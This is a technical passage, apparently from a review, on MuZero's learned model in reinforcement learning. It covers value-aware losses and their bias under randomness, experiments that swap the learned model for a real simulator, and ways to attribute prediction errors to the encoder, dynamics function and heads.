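Training can cover more policies by including those the agent followed earlier, since it has already estimated their values. Grimm and colleagues saved copies of MuZero's policy and value heads at regular intervals, keeping up to 128 at a time, and added a loss that trains the model to predict the right values for these old policies as well. Because the recorded rewards came from the current policy, the researchers corrected the targets with V-trace, which reweights recorded steps by how likely the old policy was to take them.

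They compared this version with unmodified MuZero on 57 Atari games, running each for 500 million frames with three random seeds. The original MuZero result used 20 billion frames. The added loss gave a higher final score in 32 games, a lower one in 21 and the same one in 4. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two versions game by game, gave $p = 0.044$. Some of the changes were large:

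| Game | MuZero | With past policies |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 27,530 | 141,725 |
| Road Runner | 151,639 | 571,829 |
| Wizard of Wor | 79,425 | 54,093 |
| Robotank | 53 | 25 |

Both versions had the same architecture, search and number of frames, so if the difference isn't chance, it comes from the added loss. That is decent evidence that the original objective was limiting the agent, but weaker evidence that it did so because it covered only one policy. An extra prediction task can improve a shared network in other ways, and the experiment measured scores, not how accurate the values were for other policies. Reweighting also can't supply the outcomes of actions that the current policy never takes. At the junction, 128 copies of a policy that always turns left would leave the prediction for turning right at 3.

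### Random outcomes

Value-aware model learning (VAML), which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, also trains models to give accurate values. It minimises the worst error over a whole family of possible value functions. Farahmand's 2018 variant, IterVAML, uses only the agent's current value function $v$:

$$L_{\text{IterVAML}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s} \sim \hat{T}}[v(\hat{s})] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}[v(s')]\right)^2$$

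Here $\hat{s}$ is the next state according to the model and $s'$ is the real one. The averaging comes before the squaring, so a loss of zero means that the model is value-equivalent for $v$. MuZero's value loss one step ahead, with a single real reward in the target, squares first:

$$L_{\text{MuZero}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(v(\hat{s}) - \left[r' + \gamma\, v_{\text{target}}(s'')\right]\right)^2\right]$$

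The bracket contains the reward $r'$ and the state $s''$ that follow $s'$ in the real environment. The targets come from $v_{\text{target}}$, a separate copy of the value function. MuZero uses this loss to train both the model and the value function, whereas IterVAML trains only the model.

In *λ-AC*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) argue that MuZero's joint loss is biased in stochastic environments. The true model and value function generally don't minimize it, even when the networks can represent both.

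For example, suppose an action leads to state W, worth 10, with probability 0.7, and otherwise to state L, worth 0. Give the agent a perfect stochastic model, which draws W or L with these same probabilities. The model's draw is independent of the real outcome, so the two disagree 42% of the time, and each disagreement costs $10^2 = 100$. The average loss is 42 although nothing is wrong. Two wrong solutions have a lower loss:

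| Model's prediction | Values of W and L | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| W with probability 0.7 (correct) | 10 and 0 (correct) | 42 |
| W with probability 0.7 (correct) | 7 and 7 | 21 |
| Always W | 10 and 0 (correct) | 30 |

In the second row, the agent can no longer tell a win from a loss. In the third, it overvalues the action by 3. MuZero also trains the value head on freshly encoded real states, where the targets are 10 for W and 0 for L. Suppose the model is perfect, its W and L are the same latent states as the encoder's, and both kinds of example are weighted equally. The best compromise is then 8.5 for W and 3.5 for L, which is closer to the correct values but still wrong.

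To test the effect of randomness, Voelcker and colleagues added noise to the actions of a simulated humanoid that was learning to run. Performance held up under mild noise with all the losses they compared. Under the strongest noise, MuZero's loss did no better than a baseline that doesn't use values, while IterVAML's performance dropped less. However, the algorithm they describe uses a deterministic model, and their proof relies on independent random draws from the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the bias in the proof caused MuZero's poor result.

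### Correcting the loss

Two years later, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) narrowed the claim in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. They call a loss calibrated if minimising it leads to a correct solution whenever one is available. They trace the bias to randomness in the model, and list MuZero's loss as calibrated for deterministic models, even in stochastic environments.

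They first take the value function as given and ask which model the loss favours. When the model supplies a single random sample, the expected loss splits into three parts:

$$L_{\text{IterVAML}} + \text{Var}_{\hat{T}}\big(v(\hat{s})\big) + \text{Var}_{T}\big(v(s')\big)$$

The last part, the randomness of the real outcome, doesn't depend on the model. The middle part penalises the model for predicting a spread of outcomes, even when that spread is correct. In the example, the true model's loss is $0 + 21 + 21 = 42$, and the loss of the model that always predicts W is $9 + 0 + 21 = 30$.

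Averaging over several samples from the model reduces the extra variance term in the loss but doesn't remove it. With one sample, the loss is lowest when the model predicts W every time. With two samples, it is lowest when the model gives W a probability of 0.9, and with four, about 0.77. The proposed correction, calibrated VAML (CVAML), estimates the extra variance from at least two samples and subtracts it, which moves the minimum to the correct probability of 0.7.

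The value function needs a different remedy. In a theoretical version of oracle substitution, Voelcker and colleagues replace the learned model with the real environment and prove that minimising the MuZero loss can still give the wrong value function, so the problem does not depend on model error. Subtracting the variance isn't enough here, because the corrected loss constrains only the average value over W and L. Values of 7 and 7 satisfy it as well as 10 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function with a standard loss that starts from each state separately.

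The correction was tested on small random environments with 50 states, each of which could lead to 10 others. Across 1,000 problems, CVAML reliably gave the lowest value error except when the environment was nearly deterministic. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out highly random, which kept the value function from becoming accurate.

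On seven harder tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved the humanoid results and had less effect on the dog results. The agents used the architecture of TD-MPC, a related algorithm for continuous control that uses less compute than MuZero, so the size of the effect in MuZero itself is unknown.

### Why a deterministic model can still mislead the search

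MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it avoids the variance penalty. After the gamble between W and L, it can return a single latent state worth 7. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable deterministic function exists if the state space is connected and compact, the encoder gives every state its own latent state, and everything varies continuously. Under these conditions, if some latent states are worth 0 and others 10, one in between must be worth 7. The proof covers only one step, and training may not find that function.

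The next step can go wrong. Suppose the agent now has two actions after the gamble. Claiming pays 10 in W and −10 in L, and folding pays 0 in both. The agent sees the outcome before it chooses, so it claims in W and folds in L, and the gamble is still worth 7.

In the recorded data, every claim follows a win. MuZero trains its model on the recorded actions, so the model learns that gambling and then claiming gives a reward of 10. This prediction has no error on the data. But the search can try claiming without information about the outcome, and as it runs more simulations of that sequence, its estimate for the gamble climbs towards 10. Given a safe alternative worth 8, the agent will gamble and receive 7 on average.

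The model values the behaviour policy correctly, since $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$, but it values the policy that always claims at 10 when that policy is worth 4. More data from the same behaviour policy won't change this. If the agent instead claimed and folded at random, the prediction for claiming would fall to 4. The search would then undervalue the gamble because, with one latent state for both outcomes, it can't plan to claim after a win and fold after a loss. A stochastic model could represent that plan, but training it with a MuZero-style loss on independent samples brings back the variance penalty.

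### Telling an objective fault from a fitting fault

A fitting fault remains because training has not reached the minimum of its loss, for lack of time, data or network capacity. An objective fault is present even at that minimum. An engineer can tell them apart by training for longer, collecting more data and enlarging the network, and measuring the error in the agent's predictions after each change. Error from a fitting fault should shrink towards zero, while error from an objective fault levels off above zero.

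The source of the extra data matters. At the junction, more data from the old policy doesn't change the prediction, but adding a few right turns corrects it, so the cause is missing coverage. In the claim-or-fold example, broader data turns an overestimate into an underestimate, which points to the combination of the loss and a deterministic model as the cause.

An error that levels off may come from training that got stuck rather than from a faulty objective. In the small random environments, the corrected MuZero-style loss often stalled when there was little randomness. Implementation problems can also look like a faulty objective. Earlier studies found that IterVAML diverged and concluded that it was impractical, but Voelcker and colleagues traced much of the trouble to models that predicted environment states directly. IterVAML trained well with a latent space and an additional stabilising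 loss.

A more direct check is to compare the loss of the correct answer with the loss of the agent's predictions. If the correct answer has the lower loss, training has not fully minimised the objective, and if it has the higher loss, the objective favours the error. The comparison should use fresh data, because a large network can memorise the noise in its training targets and so get a lower loss than the correct answer on the data it was trained on.

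This check doesn't need correct latent states, because MuZero's reward and value losses depend only on the predicted numbers. The correct prediction several steps ahead is the average result of taking the chosen actions from the starting state, including outcomes that did not occur in the recording. In the claim-or-fold example, on recorded play, the agent's prediction of 10 has zero error, while the true average of 4 has a squared error of 36. Finding that average requires a simulator or enough real episodes in which the agent claims regardless of the outcome.

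## What does comparison with the real environment show about the model?

The environment supplies correct rewards but not correct latent states, so an engineer can start the model and the environment from the same point, give both the same actions, and compare the rewards. When He and colleagues did this with trained MuZero agents, they found that the model's error grows with the number of steps and is larger for actions the agent rarely takes. They also found that the agents planned much better with the real environment than with the learned model. Two earlier comparisons by researchers at DeepMind were more favorable to the learned model, partly because their searches kept the policy prior and the value head, which can hide the model's errors.

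### Comparing rewards for the same actions

Take a real state $s_t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions. The environment pays rewards $r$ for these actions, and the model, after encoding $s_t$ once and applying the dynamics function $h$ times, predicts rewards $u$. The two discounted totals are

$$v_h = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \qquad\qquad \hat{v}_h = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k$$

The model's error for the sequence is $|v_h - \hat{v}_h|$. Renaming the latent states doesn't change it, because the formula uses only rewards. The value head doesn't affect it either, because both totals stop after $h$ steps and include no estimate of later rewards.

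The measured error depends on the horizon $h$. Suppose the agent in the corridor is four steps from a goal worth 1, and its model predicts the reward one step too late. With $\gamma = 0.997$, four steps forward earn a discounted reward of 0.991 in the environment and 0 in the model, so the error is 0.991. After a fifth step, the model's total rises to 0.988 and the error falls to 0.003, so an engineer who tested only five steps would conclude that the model is nearly perfect.

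To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues average over the action sequences that the policy produces in the real environment:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[v_h - \hat{v}_h\right]\right|$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged over a policy's action sequences. If the model overestimates half of the sequences by 1 and underestimates the other half by 1, its error for the policy is 0. This matches the definition of value equivalence, but the errors can still mislead planning, because a search for high predicted totals will favour the overestimated sequences.

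The policy chooses actions in real states, and the model receives the resulting action sequence. Errors the policy head makes on unrolled latent states therefore can't affect the result. Any remaining error comes from the encoder and the dynamics function, including its reward output.

### Errors for the agent's own policy

He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. They report another 20 for the Atari game Breakout, although the appendix lists only ten random seeds. They chose deterministic, fully observable environments because MuZero was designed for them. Determinism also simplifies the comparison, since a single run gives the exact reward for a sequence of actions.

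The first comparison used the easiest case, the behaviour policy, which had generated the model's training data. The test states also came from this policy. The longest horizons were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths the training loss covered.

At short horizons the errors were close to zero in all three environments. They grew steadily as the horizon increased, so the models were not value-equivalent even for the policy that had collected their training data.

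Some of this growth is expected because a longer horizon adds more terms to the formula. A model that overestimates every reward by 0.05 has an error of 0.05 after one step and 0.49 after ten, though its tenth prediction is no worse than its first. Testing whether the latent states deteriorate as the model unrolls them requires looking at the reward error at each step separately.

The errors also fell towards the end of training. He and colleagues warn against comparing errors from different training steps, since the agent visits different states at each, and suggest that the errors fell because the policy had stopped changing. In Cart Pole, for example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so almost every reward in a skilled agent's recordings is 1. A model that always predicted 1 would predict that agent's rewards almost perfectly, even if it had learned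 nothing about how poles fall.

### Errors for unlikely actions

A search has to evaluate actions that the agent might not take, so the next experiment covered every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two environments. That makes 256 sequences from each starting state in both Cart Pole, which has two actions, and Lunar Lander, which has four.

For each state, He and colleagues ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them, then averaged the errors at each rank over states and agents. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This pattern held in all three environments throughout training and seemed to become clearer over time. He and colleagues suggest that the behaviour policy becomes more deterministic, which would leave the model with less data about the alternatives.

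The loss would lead us to expect this, since the guarantee Grimm and colleagues derived covers only the behaviour policy. But the ranking doesn't prove that missing data is the whole cause, because unlikely sequences also tend to have unusual outcomes. In Cart Pole, eight pushes in the same direction can topple a pole that the agent would have kept upright, and when it falls may be harder to predict than a constant reward of one. Training on such sequences would help separate the two explanations, because if the error then disappeared, the cause would have been missing data.

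### Models and policies from different stages of training

Most of those 256 sequences are ones that no sensible agent would choose, so a model could get them wrong without much harm. It matters more whether the model can evaluate a policy that improves on the current one. He and colleagues had saved each agent's weights at several points in training, so they could test the model from one point on the behaviour policy from another. They took the test states from the same point in training as the model.

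Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. Early models made large errors on later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. With a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger everywhere, and the mismatch between models and policies from different stages grew.

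The errors on later policies limit what planning can achieve. If the model undervalues a policy better than the current one, as it did with the right turn at the junction, a longer search in that model won't find it.

The models were also less accurate for the agent's earlier policies, even though those policies had once supplied the training data. The Cart Pole and Lunar Lander agents kept only their 500 most recent games, so they had long since discarded the data from early policies. This somewhat supports adding past policies to the loss, as Grimm and colleagues did.

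### Planning with the real environment instead of the model

Prediction errors matter only if they lead to worse decisions. MuZero's ordinary search played better than its policy prior alone throughout training in all three environments. This does not prove that the model is good enough, because the search also uses the value head, which might account for the improvement.

He and colleagues therefore changed the search so that they could isolate the model's contribution. Each change rules out a different explanation:

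- They replaced the value head with random rollouts, which take random actions from a new node and add up the rewards. A good value head can then no longer make up for a bad model.
- They ran the same search with the real environment as its model. If that search also fails, the cause may be the noisy rollouts or too few simulations, and not the learned model.
- They ran both versions with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability, as well as with the policy prior. A strong prior can carry a search to good moves even if the model contributes nothing.
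- They also let the policy prior play without any search, to see whether planning added anything to it.

With a uniform prior, the search has to find good actions using the model's predictions alone. He and colleagues call this free search.

| Environment | Planning horizon | Steps in training | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 16 | 10 | Works to some extent after some training | Better than the prior alone |
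| Lunar Lander | 128 | 10 | Fails | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | 32 | 5 | Fails | No better than the prior alone |

In Cart Pole, free search needed more simulations with the learned model than with the real environment, and it performed much worse however many simulations it used. With the policy prior, search using the learned model improved on the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but by much less than search using the real environment. The search, the prior and the rollout method were the same, so this gap is due to the learned model.

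The failures in Lunar Lander and Breakout are harder to interpret. Random rollouts make the learned model predict the results of random actions, which it does least accurately. They also run for almost 13 times the training length in Lunar Lander and more than 6 times in Breakout. They stayed closest to the training length in Cart Pole, the only environment where free search partly worked. MuZero's normal search uses the value head instead of rollouts, so it is much less demanding on the model. The experiment shows that these models can't support planning on their own, but not how much their errors harm MuZero when the whole agent is working as designed.

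### How the policy prior hides model errors

In AlphaZero, whose simulator is perfect, the prior saves time by directing the search towards promising moves. If the prior did only this in MuZero, replacing it with a uniform prior should reduce performance about as much with the learned model as with the real environment, and extra simulations should make up for the loss. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, however, the change reduced performance more with the learned model, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up for the loss.

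He and colleagues propose as an explanation that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. Training pushes the policy head towards the behaviour policy's choices, which are the actions with the most data. The search rarely tries an action with a low prior, so it seldom relies on the model where data is scarce.

In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's error on the paths that the search explored was smaller with the policy prior than with the uniform one. The root visits also stayed closer to the policy head's output, by two standard measures of the distance between probability distributions. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one environment at an early stage of training.

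The policy prior can therefore hide a bad model from someone tracing a fault. An agent may play well for months and then fail after a change unrelated to the dynamics function, such as a flatter prior or a larger search budget. Either change can send the search into parts of the model that were always wrong. A prior that keeps the search out of those parts may also keep it from exploring the best action.

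He et al. speculate that MuZero's success may owe less to planning than to training a model, which produces a network that represents values and policies better than a simpler one would. An experiment by Hamrick et al. suggests that planning does contribute. They compared two kinds of agent that trained the model on five steps, used a full search to act during training, and played without search in the final test. One computed its learning targets with a one-step search, and the other with a full search. The full search led to higher scores in six of eight environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it raised the score from 0% to 88% of the complete MuZero agent's.

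The searches that produce this benefit can be shallow. Hamrick and colleagues found that a tree limited to two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. A model that is accurate for two steps and poor after ten could therefore be good enough for training.

### Search time in Go

Schrittwieser and colleagues had reported a much more favourable comparison in the original MuZero paper. They varied how long fully trained versions of MuZero and AlphaZero could search before each move in Go. Both had trained with 800 simulations per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds. MuZero matched AlphaZero even at 10 seconds per move, about 100 times the search time used in training. If its model had made longer searches less reliable, MuZero should have fallen behind.

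The result is impressive because AlphaZero's search could use the rules of Go at every position, while MuZero's could use them only at the root. But it compares two separately trained agents, each with its own network and its own policy and value estimates, rather than one agent searching first with its learned model and then with the real rules. If MuZero's model made it weaker but its value head happened to be better than AlphaZero's, the two effects could cancel and the agents would still perform equally well.

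A learned model may support stronger play than a perfect simulator. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go while using a smaller network for each position, with 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each application of the dynamics function adds to the analysis of the position by building on computation already stored in the latent state. A simulator only updates the board, so replacing the dynamics function with one would remove that extra analysis along with any errors.

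The reward comparison from the start of this section is inconclusive in Go, because the game gives no reward until it ends and Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward loss for board games. All the information about who is winning comes from the value head.

Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go. The Atari agents had trained with 50 simulations per move, and their average score rose as the search grew to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed the difference to a less accurate model in Atari, but they didn't run the Atari agents with a perfect model.

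### Giving a trained MuZero the simulator

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero in the usual way, then had the same agents search with either the learned model or the environment's simulator, using up to 625 simulations per move. They made this comparison in two Atari games, three simulated control tasks, Sokoban, and Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes), but not in Go. They tested ten agents in each of the seven environments.

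Across the environments, searching with the simulator for 25 or more simulations raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points over the agents' normal performance. The learned model therefore seems to lower MuZero's scores very little in the smaller searches the agents normally use, mostly of 50 simulations. With 625 simulations in the learned model, the median score was 4.7 points below normal, possibly because errors accumulate in longer searches. The simulator's advantage at 625 simulations was therefore larger than 2 points.

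The median also hides large differences between environments. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score. This correlation is 1 if the score always rises with more search and −1 if it always falls.

| Environment | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Hero | −0.12 | 0.08 |
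| Ms. Pacman | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |

More search reliably helped in six of the seven environments with the simulator. With the learned model, it reliably helped only in Acrobot and Sokoban, and it hurt performance in Minipacman. These figures measure how consistent the trend is, not its size. Sokoban's figure is 0.95, for example, but its gain was small because the agents already solved 96% of the puzzles.

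Ms. Pacman had by far the largest gain, with scores more than doubling at 625 simulations. But the simulator contains information that the agent can't get from the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Hamrick and colleagues note that no realistic model could match this. Part of the gain therefore comes from hidden information, and counting all of it as model error would mean blaming the dynamics function for not predicting things it has no way to predict.

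Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn, ignores the policy prior, and picks the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed with both the learned model and the simulator. Since even a perfect model didn't prevent this failure, the cause has to be elsewhere. They attribute it to the value head, which is likely to be less accurate for actions that the agent rarely takes. Sokoban has five actions, so after five simulations the search picks the one whose next state has the highest predicted value. If the best action is worth 0.9 and the value head puts a bad one at 0.95, the search takes the bad one. The policy prior would have steered MCTS away from it.

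Hamrick and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Scores were higher with the simulator, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but they also fell at 3,125 simulations and never came close to those of agents trained on the type of maze used in the test. The earlier drop with the learned model suggests that the model has errors, and the later drop with the simulator suggests that the heads do too.

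### Why the results differ

The experiments put very different demands on the model. In Go and in the tests by Hamrick and colleagues, MCTS had a trained policy prior that kept it near familiar actions and a value head that let it stop each path early. The experiments by He and colleagues removed the value head and, in free search, the prior as well. The results are compatible, because the same kind of model can do well with this support and fail without it.

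The stage of training also affects how much a better model can help. Jinke He and colleagues tested agents throughout training, including early on, when the prior was still weak and planning could add a lot. Hamrick and colleagues tested finished agents, whose policy heads had already learned most of what search could teach them. Across their seven environments, removing search lowered those agents' scores by a median of only 7.4 points, which leaves little room for a better model to improve them.

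The agents differed in size too. The latent state had 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander, while in the original MuZero's Go network it has 256 for each of the 361 points. Larger networks and far more training may well give better models, but this is a guess, because none of these studies varied network size while holding the rest fixed.

Replacing a bad model with the simulator can also yield only a small gain if another component is bad. For example, an agent might score 60 as trained, 62 with a perfect model, 65 with a perfect value head, and 90 with both. Replacing the model adds 2 points if the engineer does it first, but 25 if the value head is already perfect. The breadth-first results suggest that something similar may happen in MuZero, since a search that relied on the value head failed even with a perfect model.

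### What replacing the whole model can attribute

A search in the simulator that keeps MuZero's heads has to encode the simulated observation at every node, so the encoder stays in use even though the dynamics function is gone. Which components the swap tests depends on how much of the agent the search keeps:

| Comparison | Learned parts used with the learned model | Learned parts used with the simulator |
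|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, uniform prior | Encoder, dynamics function | None |
| He and colleagues, policy prior | Encoder, dynamics function, policy head | Encoder, policy head |
| Hamrick and colleagues, MCTS | Encoder, dynamics function, both heads | Encoder, both heads |
| Schrittwieser and colleagues, Go | All of MuZero | AlphaZero's network |

Free search gives the result that is easiest to interpret, because the search with the real environment uses nothing that the agent has learned. The gap between that search and the search with the learned model therefore measures the combined error of the encoder, the dynamics function and its reward predictions.

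When the search keeps the heads, some faults affect both sides of the comparison. Suppose the encoder in Breakout discards the ball's direction. The learned model then predicts the wrong rewards, and searching with the simulator corrects them. But the value head still has no information about whether the ball is rising or falling, so the agent keeps playing badly, and the engineer may wrongly blame the value head.

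The heads also receive unrolled latent states when the search uses the learned model, but fresh encodings when it uses the simulator. An improvement with the simulator could therefore mean that the dynamics function produced bad latent states, or that the heads can't decode good ones unless they come straight from the encoder. Telling these apart requires examining the latent states themselves.

Even the clean result from free search leaves three suspects. In the corridor, where the latent state is the distance to the goal, any of these faults makes the model predict the reward at the fifth step instead of the fourth:

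- The encoder outputs 5 instead of 4, because it always adds one.
- The dynamics function subtracts 0.8 per step instead of 1.
- The reward output pays when the latent state reaches −1 instead of 0.

Testing from other positions can distinguish the faulty dynamics function from the other two faults. From eight steps away, it predicts the reward at the tenth step, while the other two faults put it at the ninth. But no reward comparison can distinguish the encoder's fault from the reward output's, because subtracting 1 from every latent state of the first agent gives exactly the third agent's latent states and rewards. The value head could help distinguish them because it reads the same latent states. If its prediction at the start is correct, that points to the reward output. If its prediction is also one step late, a fault in the encoder explains both errors.

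## Can encoding the real next observation stand in for the true latent state?

The dynamics function's output has no ground truth, but the encoder can supply a substitute. An engineer takes the same action in the real environment, encodes the next observation, and compares the result with the dynamics function's output. This helps to separate errors that arise during unrolling from errors in the heads. But the substitute is not a true latent state, because the encoder is also learned and may be wrong, and MuZero's training never requires the two results to match.

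After $k$ actions, the unrolled latent state is $z_t^k$ and the re-encoded latent state is $z_{t+k}^0$. In a deterministic environment, they agree at every depth if one step of the dynamics function always gives the same result as one real step followed by encoding:

$$g_z(z_t^0, a_t) = z_{t+1}^0$$

Renaming the latent states changes both sides in the same way, so it can't turn a match into a mismatch, but it can change the size of a mismatch.

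Because MuZero's loss never compares latent states, a model can make perfect predictions even when its unrolled latent state differs from the encoding of the real next observation. Suppose the encoder in the corridor outputs the distance to the goal, but the dynamics function outputs the other agent's code, where a distance of $z$ becomes $100 - 10z$. After one step forward from a distance of four, the unrolled latent state is 70 and the re-encoded one is 3. If the heads treat every number above 50 as the other agent's code, all predictions are right and the training loss is zero.

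### Two paths that should coincide

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plotted the latent states of small MuZero agents trained on Cart Pole and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each network had two layers with 32 hidden units, and each latent state had only 4 or 8 numbers. The researchers reduced these states to three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

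In MountainCar, where the state consists of the car's position and velocity, the encoder mapped a grid of states to a curved and stretched but largely intact grid in the latent space. States with similar values lay close together, even though the encoder was not trained to produce such a layout.

De Vries and colleagues then plotted a successful episode as two paths through the latent space. For one path, they encoded every state in the episode. For the other, they encoded only the first state and applied the dynamics function with the same actions. The paths did not overlap, and the unrolled one seemed to run through a completely different region. They saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

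The evidence consists of three-dimensional plots, but the gap they show between the paths must also exist in the full latent space, because dropping dimensions can't move points farther apart.

De Vries and colleagues tried two penalties to bring the paths together. The contrastive penalty measures the mismatch directly:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert z_{t+k}^0 - z_t^k \rVert^2$$

An encoder could bring the contrastive penalty to zero by giving every observation the same latent state. To prevent that, the researchers blocked the penalty from adjusting the encoder's outputs at later steps, so the unrolled states had to move towards the encoded ones. The other penalty trains a decoder to recover the real state from each unrolled latent state. Both penalties kept the encoded and unrolled paths closer together in MountainCar, but the contrastive penalty was more effective.

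The penalties had mixed effects on performance. In Cart Pole, MuZero solved the task in roughly 75% of runs, meaning it got the maximum score in ten test episodes in a row. Neither penalty consistently improved performance, and performance dipped when the researchers set the penalty's weight to 0.1, the middle of the three values they tried. In MountainCar, both penalties sped up learning, especially the contrastive one, but all the agents reached the same final performance.

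Either penalty could have sped up learning just by adding feedback at every step, since MountainCar rewards the agent only for reaching the goal and MuZero otherwise has little to learn from early in training. These results therefore don't show that the gap between the paths was harmful.

A further test suggests that the gap can be harmless. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" the MountainCar agents by showing them the real state only at intervals. All the agents, including those without a penalty, still solved the task with one observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only 3. At longer intervals, most of them got worse, but one agent with the contrastive penalty and four latent numbers coped with intervals of up to 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. These results come from a single repetition, so the ranking of the agents is uncertain. But the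 standard agents could evidently act well on latent states that the encoder would not have produced.

### Comparing predictions instead of latent states

The distance between two latent states is also a poor measure of how much the agent's predictions differ. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the value head computes $a + 10b$. The re-encoded state is (0.5, 0.5), with a value of 5.5. An unrolled state of (0.9, 0.5) is 0.4 away and has a value of 5.9, an error of 0.4. Another, at (0.5, 0.6), is only 0.1 away but has a value of 6.5, an error of 1.0.

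Running the heads on both latent states and comparing their predictions is more informative. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) measured differences in policy and value this way in five games. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian et al., 2023) used the difference in value for training, with a version of IterVAML that compares the value of the predicted latent state with that of the encoded next state. The IterVAML loss could reach zero even if the value head were wrong everywhere, because the same head evaluates both states.

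### Splitting the error of a predicted return

This comparison leads to a way of dividing up the error in a prediction that the search uses. Take a path of $k$ actions that ends in a real state $s_{t+k}$. Its true return is the sum of the rewards along the path plus the value of that last state under a chosen policy:

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V^{\pi}(s_{t+k})$$

MuZero's search predicts the return from unrolled latent states. An engineer can also predict it from re-encoded ones, by encoding each real state along the path and reading off the next reward, or the value at the end:

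$$\hat{J} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i u_t^i + \gamma^k v_t^k \qquad\qquad \tilde{J} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i u_{t+i}^0 + \gamma^k v_{t+k}^0$$

Adding and subtracting $\tilde{J}$ splits the error exactly:

$$\hat{J} - J = \underbrace{(\tilde{J} - J)}_{\text{heads and encoder}} + \underbrace{(\hat{J} - \tilde{J})}_{\text{dynamics}}$$

The reward output counts as a head here, although MuZero computes it inside the dynamics function. The split comes from simple algebra and is not an established test for MuZero.

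Here is an example with two actions and no discounting:

| | First reward | Second reward | Value at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Predicted from re-encoded states | 0 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Predicted from unrolled states | 0 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Error from heads and encoder | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Error from dynamics | 0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The search underestimates the path by 0.3. The heads and encoder contribute −0.5, and the dynamics function contributes +0.2, which offsets part of their error. That +0.2 is the sum of two larger errors, −0.3 in the second reward and +0.5 in the final value.

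Suppose an engineer repairs only the dynamics function, so that every unrolled latent state matches its re-encoded counterpart. The prediction drops from 5.7 to 5.5, and the error grows from 0.3 to 0.5. An engineer who looked only at the total error would conclude that the repair had damaged the model.

The split is exact for the current agent, but it doesn't predict the result of a repair. Repairing only the heads and encoder would leave an error of +0.2 if the dynamics part stayed the same, but that part may change because its size depends on the heads. Suppose the value head multiplies a single latent number by 10, and that number is 0.46 in the re-encoded state and 0.51 in the unrolled one. Correcting the head so that 0.46 gives a value of 5 raises the unrolled prediction to about 5.54. The dynamics error in the final value then grows from 0.5 to 0.54, although the dynamics function hasn't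 changed.

The dynamics part is easier to measure than the other part because it doesn't require true values. If the agent actually took the actions on the path, the recorded observations are enough. A simulator is needed for paths that exist only in the search, and for estimating the true value at the end of a path.

If the environment is random, one run isn't enough to measure the dynamics error. In the gamble between W (worth 10, with probability 0.7) and L (worth 0, with probability 0.3), a good deterministic model returns a latent state worth 7. Re-encoding gives 10 after a win and 0 after a loss, so the dynamics part of the error is −3 or +7. Its probability-weighted average is zero, as it should be for a good model. Averaging the distances between latent states wouldn't work, because the unrolled state differs from both outcomes and the average distance would therefore be above zero.

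Theoretical bounds on planning errors can't show this kind of cancellation because they add the sizes of the errors. *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2025) studies an automated car that plans $L$ steps ahead while predicting a human driver's actions. The paper's bound adds the value error at the end of the plan, multiplied by $\gamma^L$, to a term for the accumulated prediction errors. Planning further ahead shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. In the example above, adding the sizes gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, more than twice the actual error.

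### When an error changes the action

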